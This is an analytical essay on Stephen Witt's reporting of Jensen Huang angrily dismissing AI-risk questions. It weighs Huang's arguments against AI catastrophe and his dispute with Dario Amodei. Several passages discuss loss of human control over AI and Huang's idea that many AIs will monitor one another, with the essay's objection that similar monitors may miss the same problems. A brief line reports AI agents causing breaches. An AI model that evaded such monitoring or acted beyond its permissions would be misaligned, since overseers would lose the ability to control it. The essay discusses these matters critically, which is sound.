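# Jensen Huang's angry dismissal of AI-risk questions, as reported by Stephen Witt

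## Who was talking, and what Huang said about AI risk in 2023

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's artificial intelligence. The journalist Stephen Witt interviewed him six times, for a New Yorker profile (December 2023) and then for a book (April 2025). In the profile, Huang brushes off worries about AI calmly, often with a joke. In the last interview for the book, in March 2024, he screamed at Witt when Witt again pressed him about the future. The screaming does not appear in the 2023 profile, though some retellings place it there.

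### Huang, Nvidia and Witt

Huang was born in Taiwan in 1963 and came to the United States at nine. He trained as an electrical engineer and founded Nvidia with two partners in 1993, at a Denny's in San Jose, California. He has run the company ever since, apart from a gap of less than two weeks in November 2026, when he resigned amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had voted unanimously to bring him back. The board's investigation continues.

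Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which the company introduced in 1999 for computer games. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of dots on a screen many times a second. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of simple ones at once, whereas an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones very quickly in sequence.

That turned out to suit neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Training one consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers repeatedly, with small corrections each time. In 2006 Nvidia began offering scientists CUDA, a software platform that let them use a gaming card as a cheap supercomputer. For years it had few users and lost money. Then a small group of researchers used two $500 gaming cards to train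 AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI, as Witt recounts in Modern CTO's podcast interview *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company*.

Huang saw what this meant before most of his staff did. According to an extract from Witt's book published in Air Mail, Nvidia's software team had panned the engineer Bryan Catanzaro's plan for software to speed up neural networks. When Catanzaro brought the plan to Huang, Huang cleared his schedule to spend a weekend reading about AI. By mid-2013 he was calling the project the most important in the company's history. One vice-president remembered that an email on a Friday evening announced that everything was going to deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and that Nvidia was an AI company by Monday morning.

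The bet gave Nvidia what Witt called a "virtual monopoly" in a broadcast interview, WKMS's *How Nvidia dominated the AI chip market* (2024), where he put the company's lead over its rivals at five or ten years. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) puts the share of AI tools that run on Nvidia hardware at between 80 and 90 per cent. A Wall Street analyst whom Witt quotes in the profile described AI as a war with Nvidia as its only arms dealer.

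This is a large part of why Huang's opinion of AI risk matters. The heads of AI laboratories decide how carefully to build their own systems, but Huang supplies nearly all the laboratories. He is also influential with the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), which quotes him calling the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He does accept some role for the state. In an interview that Fortune (2026) carried, he said the government was right to focus on national security.

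Huang has a business interest in his view, since slower AI development would presumably mean fewer chips sold. He also needs things from Washington, including permission to sell certain chips to China and visas for his engineers, as Witt pointed out to Fortune (2025). These interests don't make him wrong about the risk, but they are a reason to look at his arguments and not just his standing as an engineer.

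Witt came to AI from outside the field. He had studied some computer science, worked in finance and written a well-received book on music piracy, *How Music Got Free*. He told Modern CTO that he turned to AI after trying ChatGPT and concluding that it might put him out of work, so from the start he had a personal stake in what machines would leave for people to do.

Witt got access to Huang by bluffing. He told the New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile, and told Huang that the New Yorker wanted one, when neither was true. Huang gave him an hour. Witt had read some 700 newspaper articles on Nvidia and opened with a question about a car accident that Huang had once mentioned in passing on Taiwanese television. Huang liked the preparation, and the hour grew into six interviews and access to his friends and colleagues. *The Thinking Machine* (Witt 2025), the resulting book, is as much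 a biography of Huang as a history of the company. Relations seem to have soured after the profile and the book. In November 2026, Witt published a newspaper essay suggesting that Huang's displays of generosity were performative.

### The breakfast at Denny's

Witt (December 2023) brings up AI risk with Huang near the beginning of the New Yorker article *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia Is Powering the A.I. Revolution*, over breakfast at the Denny's where Nvidia started. The evening before, Witt had watched a video of a robot that looked at its own hands, as if it recognised them, and then sorted coloured blocks. The video frightened him, and he told Huang he felt that humans might soon be obsolete.

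Huang kept eating and answered, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," comparing the technology to a microwave oven. Witt objected that a robot acting on its own surely carries risks that a microwave does not. Huang replied that he had never worried about the technology. "All it's doing is processing data," he said, adding that there were plenty of other things to worry about.

It is not obvious which worry Huang was answering. "There's nothing there" makes sense as a reply to someone who thinks he has glimpsed a mind behind the robot's gaze, because an engineer who knows how the robot works can say that it has no mind. But Witt was also worried about obsolescence, and a program that only processes data, with no inner life, could still do a person's job or do damage. So even if Huang was right about what the robot lacked, he had answered only part of what Witt put to him.

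The conversation then moved to horses. Some economists have noted that the number of horses fell sharply once engines left them little to do, and have wondered whether AI could do something similar to people. Huang replied that horses have limited career options; for example, they can't type. His reply implies that horses had little to offer beyond muscle, so they had no other work to turn to when engines replaced them, while people can learn other work. But typing is a poor example, because ChatGPT had begun producing text the year before.

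Witt seems to have noticed this too, since his next worry was about his own trade. He imagined feeding his notes from the breakfast into a machine and watching it write a better article than he could. Huang told him he had a few years before that happened, and that it would happen to fiction writers first.

This is the closest Huang comes in the profile to granting one of Witt's fears, and he does so cheerfully. A question about jobs set off the shouting in March 2024, though he had joked about the same subject over pancakes in September 2023.

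### The architects, and the question of self-awareness

Huang's most cautious remarks in the profile come later, when he speaks to an audience of architects. He describes what he calls "doomsday A.I.s" and says that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person supervises a system as it runs and can correct or stop it. In this case, the person would supervise how the AI changes itself as it learns.

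Huang's rule about what an AI may learn fits a little awkwardly with his comparison of AI to a microwave oven at the breakfast, since a microwave needs no such rule. By offering the rule, he accepts that someone could build a dangerous AI and that people ought not to.

The two remarks may be consistent. Perhaps Huang thinks only a particular design is dangerous, and isn't worried because he expects competent engineers not to build it. That position assumes much more than "it's processing data" does. It requires everyone who trains a powerful system to avoid that design, including customers over whom Nvidia has little control once the chips have shipped. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Witt notes Huang did not sign, came from people who doubted that this would happen on its own.

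In the profile's closing exchange, Witt asks about self-awareness. Huang answers that a creature has to be conscious, with some knowledge of itself, and that he doesn't know where in the machine this could happen. He is slightly more tentative here than at breakfast, since not knowing how something could happen is a weaker claim than saying that it can't. His answer also suggests that he heard questions about AI risk largely as questions about whether the machine was alive. Witt reads him much the same way in the book, where he traces part of Huang's confidence to what a brain has and a neural network lacks, such as hormones, sleep and an instinct to survive.

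### No outburst in the profile

Huang is calm in all of these passages. He is dismissive, sometimes funny, and once or twice rather careful. He never shouts at Witt in the profile.

Witt's later accounts make it very unlikely that Huang shouted at him in 2023 and that Witt kept it out of the magazine. In the Air Mail extract, Witt writes that he had pressed Huang about the danger in every conversation since their first, in 2023, and had received "variations on the same answer every time". He told Modern CTO that he had known of Huang's temper, because everyone talks about it, but had never expected to see it himself. The interview in which Huang lost his temper took place in March 2024, more than three months after the profile came out.

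The outburst was probably misdated partly because the New Yorker profile also describes Huang losing his temper, but with his staff. Witt includes Huang's own explanation of why he does so. A reader who remembers Huang yelling in that piece is therefore remembering something real.

The book has much more on this. Witt describes a pattern in which Huang first sets out his reasoning in a measured voice, from premises to conclusions, and may then explode at anyone who contradicts him. He usually reprimands people in public, on the theory that others should learn from the mistake. One former employee, who had bungled a minor assignment, had to tell Huang his salary and length of service in front of three dozen executives. Huang worked out in his head what the man had earned over his whole career at Nvidia and asked for it back. The man hardly slept for three weeks. (The same man told Witt that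 when he later fell seriously ill, Huang offered to pay for all of his treatment.)

David Kirk, Nvidia's former chief scientist, thought Huang yelled deliberately, to make sure nobody forgot the lesson. That may be true of the meetings, but it fits less well with another story in the book, in which Huang ruins a complicated dish at a family gathering and screams at his stove.

Science fiction is another likely source of the mix-up, because it comes up in both texts. Witt's profile mentions in passing that Huang dislikes speculation and has never read a science-fiction novel. In March 2024, Huang angrily told Witt that he had never read Arthur C. Clarke's books and that Nvidia was not a science-fiction story. Witt believes Huang about the reading, but finds it odd because, he says, Huang named his headquarters after a Star Trek spaceship.

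*Raking in the Chips*, in the Claremont Review of Books, notes that the book grew out of the profile. The two have the same author, the same subject and much the same questions, and interviewers tend to mention both when they introduce Witt. On Modern CTO, he explains how he talked his way into the New Yorker, recounts the six interviews as a single story and, when the host asks for his favourite response, says he liked it when Huang screamed at him. He gives no date, so a listener who did not already know the order of events could not tell that the profile had come out months earlier.

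## The 2025 account: the question, the outburst and the words

Witt says that in the March 2024 interview he showed Huang an old clip about thinking machines and pressed him on what people would do once machines could do everything. According to Witt, Huang screamed at him and swore about the science-fiction writer in the clip. Nearly all the evidence comes from Witt, who has told the story in the book and in at least four interviews since. His accounts are consistent on the main event but leave some doubt about what Witt asked and Huang's exact words.

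### Before the last interview

Witt told David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, that he had kept returning to the future of AI because he thought the subject was so important, and that Huang had been "very dismissive". The conversation aired on the New Yorker Radio Hour in the WNYC Studios episode *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*.

Huang disliked questions about himself almost as much as the questions about AI. Witt told Modern CTO that he kept asking about Huang's family and why Huang did what he did, and that Huang said he hated these questions and never really answered them. When Witt asked why he alone among his brothers had been driven to do well at school, Huang shrugged and said he tried not to analyse himself like that. He also told Witt that he hoped to die before the book came out, according to PrometheusRoot's *Thinking Machine*, an unsigned summary of the book.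 So Huang may have been impatient with the whole project by March 2024, not only with the questions about AI.

Witt had also asked Huang much the same question about the future of AI, in different words, in interview after interview. At their first meeting, by contrast, he had won Huang over partly by asking only questions that no journalist had put to him before. When the host of Modern CTO asked what Huang had yelled about, Witt first cited the repetition.

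### The Clarke clip

For the last interview, Witt tried a new approach. He had found a 1964 clip of Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who later co-wrote the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Witt told Remnick that Clarke was talking about how machines may one day be smarter than men.

The clip is very probably from the BBC programme Horizon, on which Clarke made this prediction in 1964. He called the computers of the day complete morons, but expected them to start thinking within another generation and eventually to outthink their makers. He didn't find this depressing, pointing out that modern humans had replaced the Neanderthals, and said people should count it a privilege to be stepping stones to something higher. He thought biological evolution was more or less over and a much faster mechanical evolution was beginning.

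Two descriptions of the book closely match this programme. In PrometheusRoot's summary, Huang explodes over a question about "mechanical evolution superseding biology". Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts the podcast EconTalk (2026), illustrated the worry Witt put to Huang with the image of a human being in a museum, looked at as we might look at a Neanderthal.

Witt told Remnick that Huang's anger was so surprising because Clarke was an optimist too. Remnick replied that things don't end well in *2001*, in which a computer kills people. That is true, but the film came later and Witt had not shown it. He had picked Clarke, who welcomed thinking machines, so Huang was not reacting to a prediction of disaster.

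Clarke was an optimist, though, about the same prospect that frightened Witt, that machines would replace people as the most intelligent things around. Someone can think this would be good for intelligence in general but bad for humans. According to a review of the book in Stuff, Witt sees today's AI as fulfilling what Clarke predicted in 1964. He seems to have meant the clip as a forecast that was coming true, whereas Huang, judging by his reply, took it for science fiction.

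### What Witt asked

Witt's wording of the question varies between tellings. He gave the fullest version to Modern CTO, in a conversation recorded after Huang appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025 (the host mentions having listened to that episode). Witt said he had kept asking what the world would look like in twenty years, rather than next quarter. If robots did all the physical work and AI did all the mental work, would people still have a place, or would they be left behind? Would they just play tennis?

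Witt also said that he had wanted an answer "even if you don't think there's existential risk", meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control from it. This is the best evidence against the idea that Huang got angry at a question about extinction. Witt remembers setting extinction aside and asking what purpose people would have even if everything went well.

But Witt was compressing questions from several interviews into one speech nearly two years later, so this is not a transcript of what he said in March 2024. His earlier account to Remnick is also less clear. Remnick asked which jobs AI would eliminate. Witt answered that it would eliminate all of them, and that this was the question he had put to Huang. The two then discussed Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google to warn people about AI, and whom Huang, according to Witt, thinks ridiculous.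 Witt then said that Huang had started screaming when he brought "these points" up. He could have meant the jobs, Hinton's warnings or both.

Readers of the book describe the question differently again. Roberts introduced the subject on EconTalk as "the risks of AI to humanity", but in describing the last interview he talked about AI taking all the jobs and making people redundant. In a *Book review* posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, Peter McCluskey put the episode under the heading of AI risks and wrote that Witt had annoyed Huang by pushing hard on the topic. One reader who finished the book in October 2025 wrote that Huang yelled at Witt for insinuating that a calculator could make humanity go extinct.

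Only the last of these descriptions mentions extinction, and it is a reader's joking paraphrase. I would give it little weight against Witt's own account, in which the question was about obsolescence.

 

The question was still about more than employment. The Clarke clip was about machines succeeding people, and Witt had raised the dangers of AI in all the earlier interviews, so Huang may well have heard another question about catastrophe. "Asked about extinction" is too narrow a description, but "asked about jobs" leaves out the subject of the clip.

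### The outburst

Witt told Modern CTO that he "wasn't even trying to provoke him", though he had told Remnick that he wanted to push Huang a little. Both can be true, since a reporter can want a livelier answer without wanting an argument.

Witt told WNYC Studios that the clip made Huang "so mad". Huang said he had never read Clarke, and swore. The shouting then seems to have moved from AI to Witt. According to TWiT's *Inside Jensen Huang's NVIDIA Empire*, a write-up of a podcast interview from June 2025, Huang questioned Witt's professionalism and ability, and asked why he was taking part if Witt was going to waste his time. The shouting went on for 20 minutes, and Witt called it humiliating.

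According to the same write-up, Nvidia's press staff were in the room but sat frozen, too intimidated to step in. Witt said this was because Huang has trained his staff not to interfere when he erupts at someone.

"Now I saw where the fear was coming from," Witt writes in a passage from the book that readers have posted to Goodreads' *The Thinking Machine Quotes*. He goes on to say that Nvidia's executives were more afraid of Huang yelling at them than of wiping out the human race. The passage probably belongs to this scene or its aftermath, and it reads as though Witt had just been yelled at himself. But he is guessing at the executives' motives, and some of them may simply have agreed with Huang that there was nothing to fear. Bryan Catanzaro, the engineer who brought Huang into AI, does not seem to have been afraid to discuss the subject. He told Witt that he expected AI to spread through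 the solar system and to want to take care of humans.

It is less clear how the meeting ended. Roberts described a passage at the end of the book in which Witt confronts Huang with the dangers of AI, and Huang says that he is just normal, "super normal". Witt replies that he has never met anyone like him. If this came after the shouting, the two men parted on fairly civil terms, but Roberts did not give the order of events. Huang did not reassure Witt, who still has what he calls "The Fear" when the book closes, as the review in Stuff notes.

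### Which words are Huang's

Witt has given two versions of Huang's line about Clarke's books. On the radio in April 2025, he said that Huang's "exact phrase" was "I didn't read those effing books", except that Huang had actually sworn. Speaking to Modern CTO, he quoted Huang as saying "I've never read those fucking books", and added, "That's a direct quote."

The two versions mean nearly the same thing, and Huang may have said both during a long tirade. But the difference suggests that Witt quoted from memory at least once. It is safe to report that Huang said he hadn't read Clarke's books and that he swore about them. Anyone who quotes either sentence should add that the wording is Witt's rendering.

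"Super normal" has somewhat better support. Roberts was describing a printed passage to the man who wrote it, and Witt didn't correct him.

Huang's complaint about wasted time is less reliable as a quotation. TWiT's write-up gives the words "Why am I even participating in this", followed by the complaint, but Witt was acting out Huang's side of the argument on a podcast. TWiT also labels the write-up "AI-created, human-edited", so it may not reproduce Witt's exact words. The substance is believable because Witt separately told Modern CTO that Huang hates having his time wasted.

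The same write-up is the source for the 20 minutes and the frozen press staff, which Witt did not mention to Remnick, Modern CTO or EconTalk. The interview was part of *Intelligent with Two G's* (2025), an episode of TWiT's podcast Intelligent Machines. The write-up's numbers may be unreliable. In it, Nvidia is fighting for survival among 70 companies in the 1990s, but Witt told EconTalk there were 30 or 40, and the book gives at least thirty-five competitors when Nvidia was starting out. Perhaps he was counting differently, or the software or Witt made a mistake. The 20 minutes is best taken as Witt's estimate of a very long telling-off.

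Some of the book's most quotable lines about Huang and risk are Witt's own. "He saw no risk in AI at all. Zero," is Witt's summary of Huang's position, and it goes further than Huang did in 2023, when he told the architects that no AI should learn without human supervision. Witt sometimes makes Huang's views sound more absolute than they are. Witt also claimed that Huang had never offered a single political opinion, but McCluskey found that Huang had given opinions on immigration policy and export restrictions.

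Reviewers' descriptions of the scene are even weaker evidence. PrometheusRoot writes that Huang "explodes", Roberts writes that he dismisses the question "with disgust", and McCluskey describes him only as annoyed. All three are describing the same pages, so their agreement that Huang was angry adds nothing to Witt's own testimony.

### How reliable the account is

Witt told the same basic story for almost a year. He told it to Remnick in April 2025 and to TWiT's hosts that June. In March 2026 he mentioned it almost in passing on EconTalk, while discussing how Huang treats his employees: "I mean, he screams at people, he screamed at me." Roberts, who had read the book, said the argument about AI happened in Witt's last interview with Huang.

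Witt calls Huang's words a direct quote, but he mentions no recording in his conversations with Remnick, Modern CTO or EconTalk. He may well have one, since reporters usually record long interviews. None of these interviews and reviews includes a response from Huang or Nvidia, or an account from the press staff, who are the obvious witnesses.

Witt also had a reason to tell the story well, because he was promoting a book. It later won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award for 2025, according to London Futurists' *Jensen Huang and the zero billion dollar*. He told Modern CTO that he structured the book like a potboiler and ended every chapter on a cliffhanger. He is open about the bluff that got him his first interview. He also warned EconTalk's listeners that the details of Huang's anecdotes "tend to shift around a bit over time", and the same caution applies to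 Witt's own anecdotes.

Even so, Huang very probably did shout at Witt, at length, after Witt pressed him yet again about a future run by machines. The precise wording and the length are less certain. Witt describes several witnesses, all employed by Nvidia, which could easily have contradicted him. The behaviour also matches what many Nvidia employees told him about Huang's temper. The story isn't flattering to Witt, and he doesn't seem to have been out to damage Huang. PrometheusRoot complains that the book is too admiring in its treatment of the screaming.

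Witt is least consistent about whether Huang's anger was deliberate. According to PrometheusRoot's review, the book presents it as a strategic performance to shut down a line of questioning, and the reviewer thinks Witt is probably right. McCluskey similarly thinks Huang's yelling at employees always seems calculated to be productive. But Witt told Remnick, "I don't think he can help himself," and on EconTalk he said the screaming had seemed a little self-indulgent when he saw it himself, and wondered whether it was just a quirk of Huang's personality.

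Whether Huang planned the outburst affects what it shows about his view of AI. If he did, it shows that he wanted the questions to stop, but little about how he felt. If he really lost his temper, the questions had got to him, perhaps because they were repetitive or speculative, or because they touched on something he would rather not think about. When Remnick asked why the clip had made Huang so angry, Witt first answered, "I don't know."

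## Huang's reasons for rejecting the question, and the replies

Huang gives four main reasons for dismissing the idea that machines could overtake people: engineers understand the technology, AI is a tool like earlier tools, the fear comes from science fiction, and spreading it does harm. By Witt's account, Huang spent much of the March 2024 interview shouting about Clarke and about Witt's competence, so his reasoning is easier to follow in his 2025 and 2026 interviews. His reasoning holds up fairly well against predictions that AI will soon wipe out particular jobs, but much less well against the worry that people could lose control of AI.

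### "We know how it's built"

Huang told Witt in 2023 that he knew how the technology worked, and he still relies on that claim. In a May 2026 stage interview with CNBC's Becky Quick, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he said that AI is not alive and has no consciousness. He then asked, "If we don't know how it's built, how do we keep making it better?" He thinks people who say that nobody understands AI are wrong and only frighten the public.

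Huang is right that engineers build these systems. They choose a network's structure, its training data and the procedure that corrects it after each mistake. But they don't choose what the network learns, which ends up spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Engineers can improve such a system without understanding it because they only need to test whether the new version does better than the old one, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

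Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what networks have learned. The AI company Anthropic shares its work in this field, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described large language models as fundamentally opaque in July 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. So "nobody knows how it works" is an overstatement, but engineers know much less than Huang claims.

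Huang has himself explained why knowing how an AI system is built isn't enough. In No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), a podcast interview, he contrasts AI with Excel, which several hundred engineers wrote and which runs as they wrote it, whereas an AI system generates each answer anew. He also told Quick that engineers can't foresee every malfunction, so they have to release a product and fix what goes wrong. That approach is reasonable for a chatbot that makes things up, but it can't work for a failure that leaves nobody able to fix it.

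### AI as a tool

Huang's second reason, as Russ Roberts summarised it on EconTalk, is that people said the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the computer would ruin the world or take all the jobs, and it always turned out well. Roberts mostly agrees, as do many other economists.

Huang's favourite evidence is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would overtake radiologists within five years and advised people not to enter the profession. Huang says that AI has since spread throughout radiology and that the number of radiologists has gone up. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* adds that radiologists are still in short supply and that Hinton has admitted he put too much weight on image analysis.

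Huang explains this by separating a job's task from its purpose. A radiologist's task is to study scans, and the purpose is to diagnose disease. When AI speeds up the task, the hospital can treat more patients and wants more radiologists. Huang applies the same reasoning to programmers. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks pessimists wrongly assume the world needs a fixed amount of code, when it could use vastly more.

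This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a job will disappear as soon as a machine can do its most visible part, but it only works while the job has other parts that the machine can't do. Witt's question assumed there were none left. Huang told Quick he would concede that automation causes unemployment if humanity ever ran out of new things it wanted to do. That seems to be the wrong condition, because if machines can also do the work that new ambitions create, nobody has to hire people for it.

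Witt offered Roberts a different comparison, between AI and new organisms. He said AI looks wonderful in economic terms, as one more tool for making people richer, but less comforting in biological terms, because new organisms have repeatedly destroyed much of what was there before them. In Witt's telling, algae filled the air with oxygen some two billion years ago and killed almost everything alive, and humans later wiped out many of the large animals. Witt thinks the outcome depends on whether AI systems can become self-perpetuating, with a will of their own and a desire to survive. According to Witt, Huang thinks a neural network only imitates biology and so remains a tool.

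Witt may be asking for more than his examples need, since algae have no will. They did their damage because they multiplied and nothing stopped them, so Huang can't settle the matter by pointing out that a network has no survival instinct. But algae multiplied without help, while AI still runs in data centres that people build and power. The comparison shows how something could displace people without intending to, but not how likely that is.

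Quick told Huang that Hinton sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that AI ends human existence, and asked whether Hinton was completely wrong or only wrong about the percentage. Huang answered that Hinton was overlooking all the smart people working to prevent it. He said, without giving a source, that ten times as many people work on making AI safe and useful as on making it smarter.

Hinton could know about all these people and still expect them to fail. Huang's answer also suggests that the danger is possible, because nobody needs to work hard to prevent something impossible. It brings him close to saying that the danger is real but that engineers will handle it, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Quick had already objected that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground.

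Huang has two ideas about how engineers will handle the risk. First, he thinks no system will get far enough ahead of the rest to dominate them. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan*). Second, he said on No Priors that as AI gets cheaper, millions of other AIs will monitor each one.

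Having AIs watch one another works only if the watchers are dependable. AIs built in similar ways may miss the same problems, so having many of them is not a safeguard in itself. Nvidia seems to accept that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, already cause trouble. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company was stepping in by October to prevent further breaches by such agents.

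Huang gets angriest in public when someone compares AI to a weapon. In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a comparison of AI to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and isn't something countries hand to one another. Huang called this "lunacy", according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026). He told Quick that the test was simple, since everyone in the audience needed AI and none of them should have a nuclear weapon. This shows that AI is useful, which Patel had not denied. In the same conversation with Quick, Huang said countries should agree not to use AI against each other, as they already do with chemical and nuclear technology.

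### Science fiction and evidence

Huang dismissed AI warnings as "science fiction" in at least four interviews in 2026, much as he had when he shouted at Witt.

Where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above one spot on the Earth, and engineers launched the first of them in the 1960s. Huang doesn't object to bold forecasts in general. He told Rogan that AI would probably generate 90 per cent of the world's knowledge within two or three years, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan*.

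Huang's most detailed argument that the fears are unrealistic concerns "God AI", his term for a single system that has mastered human language, genomes, proteins and physics. On No Priors he said that nobody was close to building one, and that it might arrive on a "biblical" timescale. He may well be right, but a system could be dangerous without knowing everything. Huang also said that a God AI could get around any policy, so it would be pointless for governments to make any. People who worry about such systems agree that policy would come too late by then, and conclude that governments should act before one is built.

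Huang's better argument is that governments should base policy on evidence. In a July 2026 interview with Axios, he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised. He developed this argument in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in California. Huxiu's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026), a Chinese article on the event, reports him saying that estimates such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction were made up, because nobody has a solid basis for them. He wanted companies to treat safety as concrete engineering, and several independent bodies to check AI developers much as auditors check accounts.

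Huang has a point about the percentages, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Any figure is therefore largely a judgement, including a very low one. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that within a week of the summit Huang was saying there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. The short deadline makes this much easier to defend than a claim about the century, but he has no better data than his opponents.

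Waiting for a scenario to materialise works for harms that people can survive and learn from, as car makers did with crashes. With extinction, the first clear proof would come too late to use, so regulators would have to rely on smaller warnings, such as tests and near misses. Huang's practical proposal is better than his slogan on this point, because his independent inspectors would be well placed to look for those warnings.

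### The harm of scaring people

Huang also thinks that the warnings do damage even when well meant. Ma reports that in spring 2026 Huang said that if the warnings put graduates off software engineering and America then ran short of engineers, "that's hurtful". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he points to polls showing that AI is losing popularity in the United States. He fears that Americans will be slow to adopt it and fall behind, as he says Europe did after inventing much of the technology of the last industrial revolution.

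All of this bears on whether people should give the warnings, not on whether the warnings are true. That decision requires weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of keeping quiet about a real danger, and Huang talks almost entirely about the harm of a false alarm.

His evidence of harm is also rather weak. He says the world would be short of radiologists if everyone had listened to Hinton, but by his own account their number grew. Huxiu does claim that Hinton's prediction distorted the supply of new doctors and worsened shortages. On No Priors he complained that pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. Four months later he told Quick that investors had put $100 billion into startups in the previous year, which he called the largest investment in human history.

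Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* objects that optimism doesn't reduce the risks, and that Huang never explains how spending more on AI makes people safer. But the article accepts one of his concerns, regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. This could happen even if the companies believed their warnings.

Huang has become more suspicious of the sincerity of chief executives who ask for regulation. On No Priors he called their intentions "deeply conflicted", but said he couldn't guess what they had in mind. By September 2026 he was saying that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", a phrase Hong (2026) used as a headline.

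That explanation doesn't fit everyone who has warned about AI. Hinton left Google to speak out. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with everyone's lives. Huxiu notes that he left two months before he was due to receive more shares.

### Huang's public statements, 2025–2026

The quotations below come from public interviews and events, not from Huang's last interview with Witt, though articles about his temper could easily confuse the two.

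| Date and setting | What Huang rejected | What he granted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | People losing control to AI is "extremely unlikely" | "I don't think anybody really knows" where AI leads | Ticong |
| January 2026, No Priors | An "end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative" | Sensible people are among the critics' ranks, and AI still needs work to make it safe | No Priors |
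| March 2026, interview at Nvidia's GTC conference | Stories that "scare the living daylights out of policy makers" | Genuine warnings differ from rhetoric meant to scare | Stratechery |
| April 2026, Memos to the President podcast | Predictions by chief executives with a "God complex" | Arguing for guard rails is important | Ma |
| May 2026, Milken Institute | The claim that nobody knows how AI works | Governments should regulate AI in cars and medical devices | Milken Institute |
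| July 2026, Axios | The end of humanity is "complete nonsense" | | Axios |

The January entry loosely paraphrases Huang's clearest concession. He said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), which quotes a Business Insider report. He also acknowledged that "a lot of very sensible things are being said", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. He complained that 90 per cent of the messaging was about the end of the world.

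Rogan's question was similar to the one Witt raised with the Clarke clip. He told Huang he didn't assume that AI would do harm, but feared that humans would lose control and no longer be the "apex species". He then asked whether that was funny. Huang said no, he just thought it wasn't going to happen. So Huang can answer this question calmly, at least in front of a large audience and when the person asking hasn't already asked it several times.

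In these interviews, Huang treats predictions about jobs and predictions about extinction as one kind of exaggeration. His "God complex" remark was mainly about a forecast that AI would wipe out half of graduate jobs. In July he dismissed the end of humanity and the loss of half of all American jobs as "complete nonsense" in consecutive sentences. But his best evidence, the radiologists, concerns only jobs. A mistaken forecast about hospital staffing is very weak evidence about whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

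Huang's language about extinction has hardened, from "extremely unlikely" in December 2025 to "0% chance" in September 2026, though the later figure covered only the years to 2030. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also told a Dreamforce audience that September that doom predictions "are hurtful". His practical position has changed less, and he has kept saying that AI needs safety work and that he prefers rules for particular uses to rules for AI in general.

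### The dispute with Amodei

Huang's best-known opponent in this argument is Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, buys Nvidia's chips and has Nvidia as an investor. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Asked about this in Paris that June, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He claimed that Amodei thought AI so scary, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted companies to develop AI in the open, not "in a dark room".

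Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI. He had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. On a podcast in July, Amodei called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Lichtenberg reports that Amodei also said he got very angry when people called him a doomer, a dismissive label for those who warn of catastrophe from AI.

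Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 per cent within a few years. Amodei said this taught him how urgent it is to solve such problems, and he thinks AI is the way to solve them. He warns about the risks because he wants the benefits, and he called the view that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

Amodei seems to be right about what he said. Huang didn't quote him saying that only Anthropic should build AI, and asking for rules that cover one's own company is a different position. Nvidia replied that lobbying for regulatory capture against open source (models that anyone can download and modify) would make AI less safe. That could be a fair criticism of a particular rule if small developers couldn't afford to comply with it, but it doesn't show that Huang described Amodei's views accurately.

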